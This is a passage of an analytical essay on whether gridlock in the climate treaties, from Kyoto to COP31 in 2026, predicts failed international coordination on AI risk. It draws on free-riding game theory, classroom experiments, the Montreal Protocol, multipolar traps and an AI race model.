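# The pessimist case that climate treaty gridlock predicts failed global coordination on AI risk

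## The argument and the climate record behind it

Governments have negotiated over greenhouse gas emissions since the early 1990s, and emissions are higher now than when the talks began. Some people who worry about advanced AI think it may come to endanger humanity, especially if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and that only an agreement among the major powers could slow or stop the work. They conclude from the climate talks that no such agreement will be reached, or that none will hold.

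On this view, climate change and AI risk are both collective action problems, in which all would gain if all acted but each has a reason not to. The argument has four steps.

1. The climate treaties failed.
2. Free riding made them fail: each country could enjoy the benefit of other countries' cuts without paying for its own.
3. AI has the same structure with stronger temptations, since a state that holds back gives up wealth and military power and may watch a rival take both.
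4. States will therefore fail to restrain AI too.

People rarely state all four. More often they mention the climate talks in passing, assuming everyone knows they went badly. Their conclusions range from "this will be hard" to "this cannot work".

### Who makes the argument

In the most developed recent version of the argument, a critic responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, argues that individual action, corporate self-regulation and local bans are not enough against superintelligence, because closing one company or one country's data centres would not change the overall trajectory. He wants a global treaty that restricts the specialised hardware used to train and run frontier systems. The critic agrees with him that violence against AI researchers is wrong and useless, but denies that international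 law could prevent extinction either.

The critic first argues that treaties in general are weak. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in 1994 in return for written guarantees from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it. The critic then argues that the incentives are different for AI. Soviet and American leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas a state that builds superintelligence first may expect to win outright and prevent retaliation. The critic thinks this expectation is probably mistaken, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe whoever built it, but argues that governments act on the payoffs they perceive.

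A treaty of the kind Yudkowsky wants would need nearly everyone to be terrified of superintelligence, and experts still disagree about the danger, much as they once did about global warming. Scientists eventually reached a consensus on climate, but most countries then did little of substance because their reasons for ignoring it outweighed the risk they perceived. The critic expects worse from AI, because decisive evidence of the danger may arrive too late to act on, whereas the evidence on climate accumulated while there was still time to use it.

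The remaining points concern enforcement. The United States and other powers often make large threats and then back down, so a rival might not expect to be punished for violations. A training run spread over thousands of ordinary servers is harder for inspectors to find than a uranium enrichment plant, and better algorithms keep reducing the hardware that developers need. Finally, a treaty that some countries evade could be worse than none. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for some fifteen years after the convention banning such weapons came into force, and an AI treaty might likewise stop the most careful laboratories while authoritarian programmes carried on. The critic proposes no alternative plan, only a much wider search for one.

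Climate does a fairly small job in all this. It supports one claim, that agreement among scientists does not by itself move governments, and the rest of the case hangs on nuclear and biological weapons, on Ukraine and on the physics of computer chips. Someone who demolished the climate comparison would leave most of the critic's case standing. The comparison also has a gap in it. Climate scientists do not, as a body, regard warming as a threat of extinction, so the feeble response to their consensus is weak evidence about what governments would do if they believed that a technology would kill everyone, their own leaders included. (The North Korean example is less damning than it sounds, too. The country joined the treaty in 1985 and tested its first weapon in 2006, and a 21-year delay on AI would be worth a great deal.)

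The legal scholar Simon Chesterman made a milder version of the argument in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security in 2023. He gave three reasons why governments talk so much about regulating AI and do so little. Power over the technology has moved from public bodies to companies, states fear that strict rules will drive innovation abroad, and global processes for handling collective action problems are dysfunctional, a condition "epitomized by the climate crisis". Chesterman treats the climate talks as a symptom of a wider problem with international institutions, which he still hopes to repair. He proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, but conceded that diplomats negotiated the IAEA with Hiroshima and Nagasaki fresh in mind and that AI has caused no comparable shock. His argument suggests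 that coordination is possible but unlikely before a crisis.

The comparison had been around for years by then. In an online discussion some time after the 2008 financial crisis about whether anyone could ban AI research, one participant asked whether the world might halt technological progress altogether. The participant anticipated the objection that any such effort would fail as the global warming accords had, only far more completely, and rejected it on the odd ground that Europe and America had recently proved rather good at stopping their own economic growth. This is the earliest example here, and the participant's anticipation of the argument suggests that it was already familiar.

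### Remarks that sound similar

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared AI with climate change in 2023 without predicting that coordination on AI would fail. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) reports his interview with the Guardian shortly before Britain's summit on AI safety. Hassabis complained that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate and was living with the consequences. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said, in remarks that Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reproduces. He wanted to begin with a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, then add an international laboratory for safety research and perhaps one day an auditor like the IAEA. These proposals assume that the world can coordinate faster on AI than it did on climate.

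*The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reports a different point from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. Hinton said the remedy for climate change is clear ("just stop burning carbon"), while for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". His comparison is about whether we know the remedy and doesn't address whether states would adopt it. He also called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic", but because he thought China would continue if the United States stopped, not because of the climate talks.

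Pessimism about AI also doesn't require pessimism about treaties. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the thesis stated in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, yet they campaign for an international ban. On the book's website, under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they grant that a reckless state might gamble if it thought the odds were good. They answer that the odds are not good, and that rogue states would have much less reason to cheat if most of the world understood this: "They don't want to die either." They and their critic agree about the danger and largely agree that perception drives behaviour, but they disagree about whether perception can change in time.

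### From Kyoto to Antalya

In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, governments promised to avoid dangerous warming but accepted no binding limits on emissions. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, their first attempt at binding limits, industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. The European Union took a target of 8 per cent, the United States 7, and Canada and Japan 6 each. Developing countries, including China and India, had no binding targets.

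Because of that exemption, the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol. Months before the protocol was adopted, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound rich countries but not poor ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it but emitted far more than its target allowed. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving, and it left a year later, which let it avoid buying credits to cover the excess.

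The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their targets as a group, though some did so by buying credits. This is evidence against the view that states simply break climate treaties. But the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc after 1990 had made the group's target easy to meet before any country acted, and the 2008 recession helped again. The treaty was also too narrow to make much difference to the atmosphere, since emissions grew in the countries without targets.

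Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but produced only a short political accord, which a handful of leaders had drafted in the last hours. Several states objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. The next treaty, the 2015 Paris Agreement, built on the accord's goal of keeping warming below 2°C and its invitation to each country to list whatever cuts it was prepared to make.

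The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned that invitation into a system. Its members aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue 1.5°C. Each government chooses its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and renews it every five years. The agreement legally requires governments to submit a pledge and report on it, but not to achieve it, and its compliance committee cannot punish them. Almost every country joined on these terms.

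US membership in the Paris Agreement has since changed with each new president. Donald Trump took the country out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in early 2021, and Trump ordered a second exit on returning to office. That exit took effect on 27 January 2026, and departure from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The US government had no official presence at COP31, the latest UN climate conference, but many Americans attended. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, described lawmakers and governors, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, promising that their country would rejoin Paris "with humility".

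COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, ran two days over and ended on 22 November 2026 without a cover decision, the document in which governments state their common political conclusions. That had not happened since Copenhagen, as European Parliament Research noted in *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). More than 130 parties refused a draft that did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, while Russia and a Saudi-led coalition of oil exporters refused any draft that did. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the European Union, arguing that many developing countries were willing to adopt the weak text.

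The obstacle on the last day of COP31 was the consensus rule, which lets a few governments block the rest. Free riding may explain why oil exporters and others will not pay for cuts, but not why a majority of 130 countries could not adopt its own statement. The talks still produced some agreement. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* that the Turkish presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists a voluntary pledge by around 80 nations to get 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

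### How badly did the treaties fail?

Climate treaties have done very badly against their own goals. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with those goals every year. Its October 2026 report, whose summary Desdemona Despair reprinted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference far inside the margin of error. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable". For even a 50 per cent chance of returning to that level by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but countries would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent if they kept every new pledge.

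The outlook for carbon dioxide alone is no better. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but attributes part of the fall to the oil shock that followed the conflict in Iran. With deforestation and other land-use changes included, the total rises from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, which Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026) identifies as the highest of any year.

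A treaty can miss its target and still change the outcome, however. The pessimist's first step therefore depends on how much warming we would have had without the treaties. Nobody can observe that, so analysts usually use what forecasters expected before Paris. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a Tạp chí Môi trường article that restates UNEP's 2025 findings, gives 3 to 3.5°C by the end of the century. *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, an Inside Climate News article reprinted by e-mc2.gr, gives a higher figure of "as much as 5 degrees", but that describes how bad warming might have got, so it is a poor baseline for a central estimate.

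UNEP's latest projections are 2.8°C if governments merely continue with current policies and 2.6°C if they carry out their pledges, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Set against 3 to 3.5°C, current policies have taken somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7°C off expected warming. The lower end of that range is close to noise, because the projections jump about from year to year:

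| UNEP report | Current policies | Pledges carried out in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP said in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) that 0.1°C of that year's apparent improvement came from changes in method, and that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. Emissions growth rates are a steadier measure. By UNEP's figures, greenhouse gas emissions rose by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. Growth slowed at about the time of the Paris Agreement, which suggests but does not establish that the agreement contributed.

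UNEP said in 2025 that Paris had played a key role in lowering projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Bill Hare, who runs the think tank Climate Analytics, told Inside Climate News that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". Neither quantified the agreement's effect, and both work within the process they were praising. Cheap clean energy has at least as good a claim to credit for the bend as the treaties do. Solar and wind power have exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and the Global Carbon Project calculates that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. Half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid are in China, which had no binding target under Kyoto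 and sets its own under Paris.

The effects of the treaty and of technology are hard to separate, and any estimate of each one's share would be a guess. Solar panels became cheap partly because Germany subsidised buyers from 2000 onwards and China then subsidised manufacturers. The climate talks may have encouraged the German subsidies more than the Chinese ones.

By one measure, the critic is right that most countries did little of substance. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by a total of 7.2 billion. But the 124 include China, which has built more clean energy than any other country. If the treaties deserve a fair share of the credit for the slowdown, the pessimist should say that they achieved much less than they promised, rather than that they failed. The pessimist can still say they failed if cheap technology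 deserves nearly all the credit, because a government that builds solar farms to save money has not restrained itself for the sake of others.

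## Free riding as the explanation of climate gridlock

In the second step of the argument, the pessimist blames free riding for the poor record of the climate treaties. Free riding is easy because nobody can shut a country out of the benefits of a stable climate. If free riding is why governments did so little, they should also do little about other problems with the same structure. If something else held them back, the climate record is much weaker evidence about AI.

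### Ten countries

Suppose ten equal countries must each decide whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a country 4 and gives each of the ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone has a net loss of 3. If all ten cut, each pays 4 and receives 10, a net gain of 6. But if nine cut and one doesn't, the holdout receives 9 and pays nothing.

Each country is better off by 3 if it doesn't cut emissions, whatever the other nine do. All ten can work this out, so nobody cuts and everyone gets 0 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting, whatever the others do, even though all would do better if all cooperated. Nobody in the example is ignorant or malicious, and better climate science would help only if it changed the payoffs.

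Governments meet year after year, however, so each can deter free riding by threatening to stop cutting emissions if anyone else stops. Game theorists have proved that such threats can sustain cooperation among any number of players who care enough about the future. Judging by that result alone, the climate talks should have had a good chance of success.

### Why treaties end up small or shallow

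In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett objected that governments would often not carry out the threat. He developed an idea from his *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty that each member prefers to keep, given what the others do, without being compelled by an authority above states.

Suppose all ten countries have agreed to cut emissions and one cheats. The others punish it by suspending their own cuts for a while, and it makes amends by cutting alone. During the punishment, each of the nine gets a payoff of 1 from the cheat's cut. If they forgave it and all went back to cutting, each would get 6. The cheat knows that this will strongly tempt them to forgive.

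With only five countries, going back to cutting would give each 5 − 4 = 1, the same as they get by punishing, so they lose nothing by carrying out the threat. With six, going back to cutting would give each 2, which is more than they get by punishing, so the threat is again not credible. Five is therefore the largest group that can sustain full cooperation.

Barrett reached the same number by asking which countries would join a treaty, generously assuming that members always keep their word. In a treaty of four, each member's costs and benefits would both be 4, so the treaty wouldn't be worth having. With five members, each would gain 1. None of the five would leave, because the other four would then stop cutting emissions and the leaver's gain would fall from 1 to 0. A sixth country would gain 2 by joining but gains 5 by staying out, so it doesn't join. Half the world's countries therefore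 cut emissions and gain 1 each, while the rest gain 5 each from those cuts.

In this model, the number of treaty members is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of the cost of cutting to the benefit. The table applies this rule to ten countries, keeping the benefit of each cut at 1 and varying the cost.

| Cost of cutting | Countries in the treaty | Total gain if all ten cut | Total gain under the treaty |
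|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The result is perverse. When cutting is cheap and the world has most to gain, only two countries join, because two are enough to make the treaty worth keeping and the other eight can leave them to it. All ten join only when cutting costs nearly as much as it is worth to everyone together, and then the treaty hardly matters. (If the cost falls below 1, each country gains by cutting on its own. The dilemma disappears, and nobody needs a treaty.)

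Small treaties can work very well. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea, which had brought the animals close to extinction. As the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization describes in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, shared their catch with the other two. If a member broke the rules and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the treaty. All four would then have lost, and the threat was believable because there were so few members.

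Barrett also argued that getting countries to join is harder than getting members to comply. The worst a member can do to the others is behave as though it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep it in the treaty will also make it comply. This fits Kyoto rather well, since absent countries weakened the protocol more than noncompliant members did.

Paris seems to deal with the problem the other way, by requiring so little that everyone can sign. Climate treaties without penalties for outsiders tend to bind either a few countries to a lot or many countries to little, a pattern William Nordhaus (2015) calls the "small coalition paradox" in *Climate Clubs*.

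Barrett's model is crude, as he acknowledges. It assumes that countries are identical and that each either cuts emissions or doesn't. In reality, China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce more than half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so a treaty with very few members could still cover most emissions.

### Making outsiders pay

The economist Nordhaus modelled free riding and proposed a remedy. In his model, a government acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its country's share of world output multiplied by the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. A country with a tenth of the world's output therefore counts only a tenth of the damage. The average carbon price across actual economies would then be about 12 per cent of the efficient level. Treaties without penalties would raise it only slightly, because groups of more than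 two or three countries break up.

His remedy is a "climate club". Members adopt a minimum carbon price, say $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus calculated that if the tariff were 2 per cent and every other region were in the club, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out. Its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage to other countries, so the penalty is roughly the right size. By his estimates, fairly low tariffs would bring most countries in as long as the club's carbon price didn't go above $50.

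Tariffs work better than Barrett's punishments because they don't hurt the punisher. A country that punishes a cheater by suspending its own emissions cuts makes the climate worse for itself. In Nordhaus's model, a country gains from imposing a modest tariff on outsiders, so it has no reason to relent.

The proposal's main weakness is the risk of retaliation. Nordhaus wants governments to amend trade law to prohibit outsiders from responding with their own tariffs, but an outsider the size of China or the United States might do so anyway. The club's tariff also puts pressure on outsiders only if enough of their customers are in the club. Still, the proposal shows that free riding need not doom a treaty, because governments can change the payoffs by linking climate cooperation to a benefit they can withhold, such as access to their markets.

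### The experiments

Real people may not behave as these models predict. In a 2008 study, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave 30 groups of six students a simplified version of the climate problem. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group's account reached €120, or €20 per student, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all the money they had left, with a probability of 90 per cent for ten of the groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest.

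Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. The failures at 10 per cent are unsurprising, since a student who gave nothing could expect to keep €36 on average, against €20 for one who paid a fair share. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because half the groups missed the target even though members of a group that gave nothing could expect to keep only €4 each.

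Those students could not talk to each other. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let their players make proposals and pledges, as diplomats do, and varied what the players knew about the danger. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15.

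When the students knew both the threshold and the loss, eight groups out of ten avoided the catastrophe. In each of the other two, one person caused the failure by breaking a pledge. When the students knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided the catastrophe. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Groups contributed 77 chips on average, too few for any chance of safety. Only one group in ten reduced the probability of catastrophe at all, and only to 93 per cent. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups in ten reduced it, the best of them to 80 per cent.

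The collapse occurred because uncertainty about the threshold turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is known to be 150, a student who holds back a fair share of 15 chips saves €6 but causes everyone, including himself, to lose €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above the hundredth reduces the risk of that loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. With the usual €0.05 return added, the chip is worth €0.20 to the student and €2 to the group, but it costs the student €1.

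Students who did not know the threshold also proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, and pledged nearly 16 chips each, but contributed fewer than 8. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in the climate talks, where governments agreed on a temperature limit, pledged too little to meet it and might then do less than they had pledged. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments with the same result, and adds that people still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

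Experiments with students playing for the price of a meal can show that changing one feature of a problem, with everything else held fixed, is enough to make cooperation collapse among people who understand the rules. No study of actual treaties could isolate a cause so cleanly. But the experimenters chose the payoffs, so the results can't establish that governments face those payoffs or would recognise them. Unlike the students, states can also renegotiate for decades and punish each other through trade. The experiments also leave out domestic politics, which is the cause of gridlock in the main rival explanation. A student who wants to contribute doesn't have to overcome a coal company's opposition or win a parliament's approval.

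### Trouble at home

The political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018, final version 2020) that the free-riding theory has far more influence than the evidence justifies. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials and other insiders, and concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty is in force. Some policies help some groups within a country and hurt others, such as people in coal regions, who know they stand to lose. What a government does depends on which groups win.

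The timing of many climate policies supports critics of the free-riding explanation. Finland, Sweden and Norway began taxing carbon in 1990 and 1991, before the first climate treaty existed. The European Union, Japan and Canada ratified Kyoto after George W. Bush had rejected it. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* noted that in the last months of 2020, as the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, the European Union raised its 2030 target to a 55 per cent cut, Britain raised its own to 68 per cent and China promised to reach zero emissions by 2060. If fear of free riders had governed these decisions, governments would have been less likely to make them when such a large emitter was pulling out.

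There is also direct evidence of lobbying. In 2001 State Department officials prepared notes for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, a group that represented oil companies and other heavy industry. According to the notes, Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the group's input.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the tests were uninformative because Aklin and Mildenberger had misread what standard models of collective action predict. The models do not imply that countries will copy each other, or that they will do nothing without a treaty. In the ten-country example, not cutting is each country's best choice whatever the others do, so a country has no reason to respond when another one quits. In Nordhaus's model, governments cut emissions even without a treaty, up to the point where further cuts would cost their own country more than they save it. European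 governments' continued action after the American exit is therefore consistent with free riding, as long as they did much less than the world needed.

I think this reply succeeds against the tests, but if free riding is compatible with both action and inaction, and with both copying and not copying, then the poor climate record can't do much to confirm it either. Aklin and Mildenberger had made a similar point, that the two theories often predict the same behaviour. They answered the criticism in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), and the title strongly suggests that they hadn't changed their minds.

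One prediction separates the theories. If governments ignore the damage they do to others, large countries should price carbon higher than small ones, because they bear more of the damage themselves. Sweden has about half a per cent of the world's output, so in Nordhaus's model, with global damage of $25 a tonne, it would charge about 13 cents a tonne. Its carbon tax has been above $100 a tonne for years. The United States, the world's largest economy, has no national carbon price. Two countries are weak evidence, but carbon prices around the world in 2020 also showed no clear tendency to rise with a country's size.

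Evidence on whether countries respond to each other is mixed. Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, calculated that for every tonne the United States has pledged to cut, the rest of the world has pledged between 2.5 and 10.8. They suggest that American policy can prompt other countries to make pledges, but the ratio can't show this because those countries might have pledged anyway. The low estimate of 2.5 tonnes is also not generous, since the rest of the world emits well over five times as much as the United States.

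*They reduce, we reduce* surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, and found that those who thought other countries were making an effort were more willing to support climate policies at home. This is a problem for the view that other countries' behaviour is irrelevant to domestic politics. It is also a problem for the free-riding explanation, because in a prisoner's dilemma other people's efforts are no reason to make one's own. The respondents seem to care about fairness.

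The two explanations can also both be true. In the Senate vote before Kyoto, senators objected both to the exemption for poor countries and to any serious harm to the American economy. A senator from a coal state could sincerely resent Chinese free riding while also finding that objection useful for protecting the state's coal industry.

### Why ozone was different

Free riding alone can't explain the climate record, because governments have overcome it on another global problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, by restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. Industry used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. As with the climate, every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it helps protect it. Yet every country joined the protocol, and together they have phased out nearly all the chemicals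 it covers.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that taking part in the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Acting alone would have cost the same and yielded about $1.4 trillion in benefits. Even if the agency overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained by banning ozone-depleting chemicals on its own, and it had already banned CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s. Rich countries never really faced a prisoner's dilemma here. The FAO analysis concludes that the treaty may not have achieved much more than these countries would have done anyway.

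Substitutes for CFCs kept costs down and weakened the opposition. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits. It had good prospects of selling the replacements.

Poorer countries had less to gain and more reason to stay out, so the design of the treaty mattered a good deal. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay developing countries the extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, so manufacturers could not move to a non-member country and export from there. A country that stayed out lost access to these markets, and the loss grew as more countries joined. Barrett pointed out soon after Kyoto that its negotiators had borrowed several features of the Montreal Protocol but left out the trade penalties.

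Both theories can explain the Montreal Protocol's success. Free-rider theorists can point to the payoffs and the trade ban, while Aklin and Mildenberger could point to DuPont. Both theories also imply that climate change is a harder problem. The whole economy depended on fossil fuels, cheap substitutes for most of their uses arrived decades later, and oil companies had no replacement product they could expect to be as profitable.

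### Two places to look

For AI, the two accounts imply different obstacles. If free riding blocked climate action, the main danger is that states will stay out of an AI agreement and profit from its members' restraint. Negotiators should then look for something like the Montreal trade ban, which lets members withhold a benefit from outsiders while losing little themselves. The Magdeburg experiments add a reason for worry, because cooperation in them failed when the threshold for catastrophe was unknown, and nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become catastrophic.

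If domestic industry blocked climate action, forecasts about AI coordination should consider lobbying at home as much as distrust abroad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists corporate indifference and coordination failures as separate factors that make every AI risk worse. A government could trust its rivals completely and still refuse to restrain AI because its own developers, chipmakers and investors would lose too much. A government that could overcome opposition from its own industry might make some progress before any treaty existed, as the Nordic countries did with carbon taxes.

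Fear of free riding and corporate resistance to regulation will be hard to tell apart from the outside, since a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to warn that foreign rivals won't stop. One test is whether the company accepts rules that would bind those rivals too. DuPont accepted such rules for CFCs, but it expected to sell substitutes. An AI developer told to stop building more powerful models could keep selling its existing ones, but that may not be enough for investors who paid for the next ones.

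## Multipolar traps and the race to build AI

An AI company may dislike the race it is in and still feel unable to leave. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the best-known account of how competition traps people in this way. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) he described multipolar traps, in which competition forces everyone to give up something they value and leaves them all worse off. (Moloch is the ancient god whose worshippers, by tradition, burned their children in return for victory in war.)

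A multipolar trap begins when one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something, such as clean water or decent working conditions. The others must then do the same or fail. Once they all have, nobody has an advantage and what they gave up is gone.

One of the essay's fourteen examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms that could each earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste. He earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699, and soon they disconnect their filters too.

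Another example is the arms race. By Alexander's figures, large countries spend 5 to 30 per cent of their budgets on defence. If they all halved their armies, they would be no less safe, but a country that disarms alone risks invasion.

These two traps differ in how much a party can lose by cooperating alone. The lake is a case of free riding, where a farmer who keeps his filter loses a dollar for each neighbour who cheats. In the arms race, a country that disarms may cease to exist. Climate change is much more like the lake. Sweden has taxed carbon heavily for years without any rival overrunning it. AI is more like the arms race if superintelligence would give its first owner lasting power over everyone else. In that case, a government that paused AI alone could lose everything, compared with the small loss from cutting emissions alone.

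### What holds the traps back

Alexander thought four things had kept such traps from destroying everything people care about.

- Excess resources allow people to spend time on art or friendship without losing out to those who don't.
- Physical limits make some sacrifices unprofitable. Even the cruellest slaveholder had to let his slaves eat and sleep.
- Competitors often win by giving people what they want, since companies need customers and politicians need votes. Alexander called this utility maximization.
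- Coordination allows people to agree on rules and punish those who break them.

He expected technology to weaken all four. Machines don't need sleep. Minds that could copy themselves would soon use up any spare resources. Companies with robots would no longer have to attract workers, and people without wages would not be customers. The internet might help people coordinate, but coordination works only while the people coordinating hold most of the power, and a superintelligence would take that power from them.

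On this account, coordination needs agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments provide both within a country, but no higher authority provides them for governments. However, Alexander also counted friendships, guilds and students who shun cheats as enforcement. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban similarly enforced an agreement without a higher authority.

None of the essay's fourteen examples is a climate treaty, though pessimists sometimes cite it as an explanation of why such treaties fail. It mentions global warming only twice, in passing, as a possible side effect of growing coffee and as the subject of a bad public debate. The essay therefore provides no evidence that free riding ruined the climate talks.

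Its hope isn't a treaty either. Alexander doubted that any society could wall itself off from competitors who made the sacrifices it refused to make. He hoped instead for a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition for good. A reader who took this to heart might well decide to build the right AI before someone else built the wrong one, which is a reason to race. (By 2026 Alexander supported a deal between the United States and China.)

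One critic objected that the essay treats people as entirely selfish, and that many of the traps would disappear if people were only 95 per cent selfish. The essay imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses, a rule that survives even though everybody hates it. The critic argued that somebody would complain about it at a family dinner, the family would not kill them, and the idea would spread to other households. Most real dilemmas also repeat, so people learn whom to trust, and the critic found little sign of countries competing to weaken their pollution rules.

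This is a good objection to the essay's gloomier claims about ordinary life, but it applies less well to the atmosphere or AI. People in a town can avoid cheats and deal with neighbours they trust, but no country can share its climate only with countries that cut emissions. The students in the Magdeburg experiments weren't wholly selfish either, since they gave money they could have kept, and their groups still failed when nobody knew where the threshold was. On global warming, the critic expected most of the progress to come from solar power and other technology. That prediction has held up rather well, but it doesn't show people overcoming selfishness.

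### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster and spend less on safety for fear of being overtaken. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

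A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

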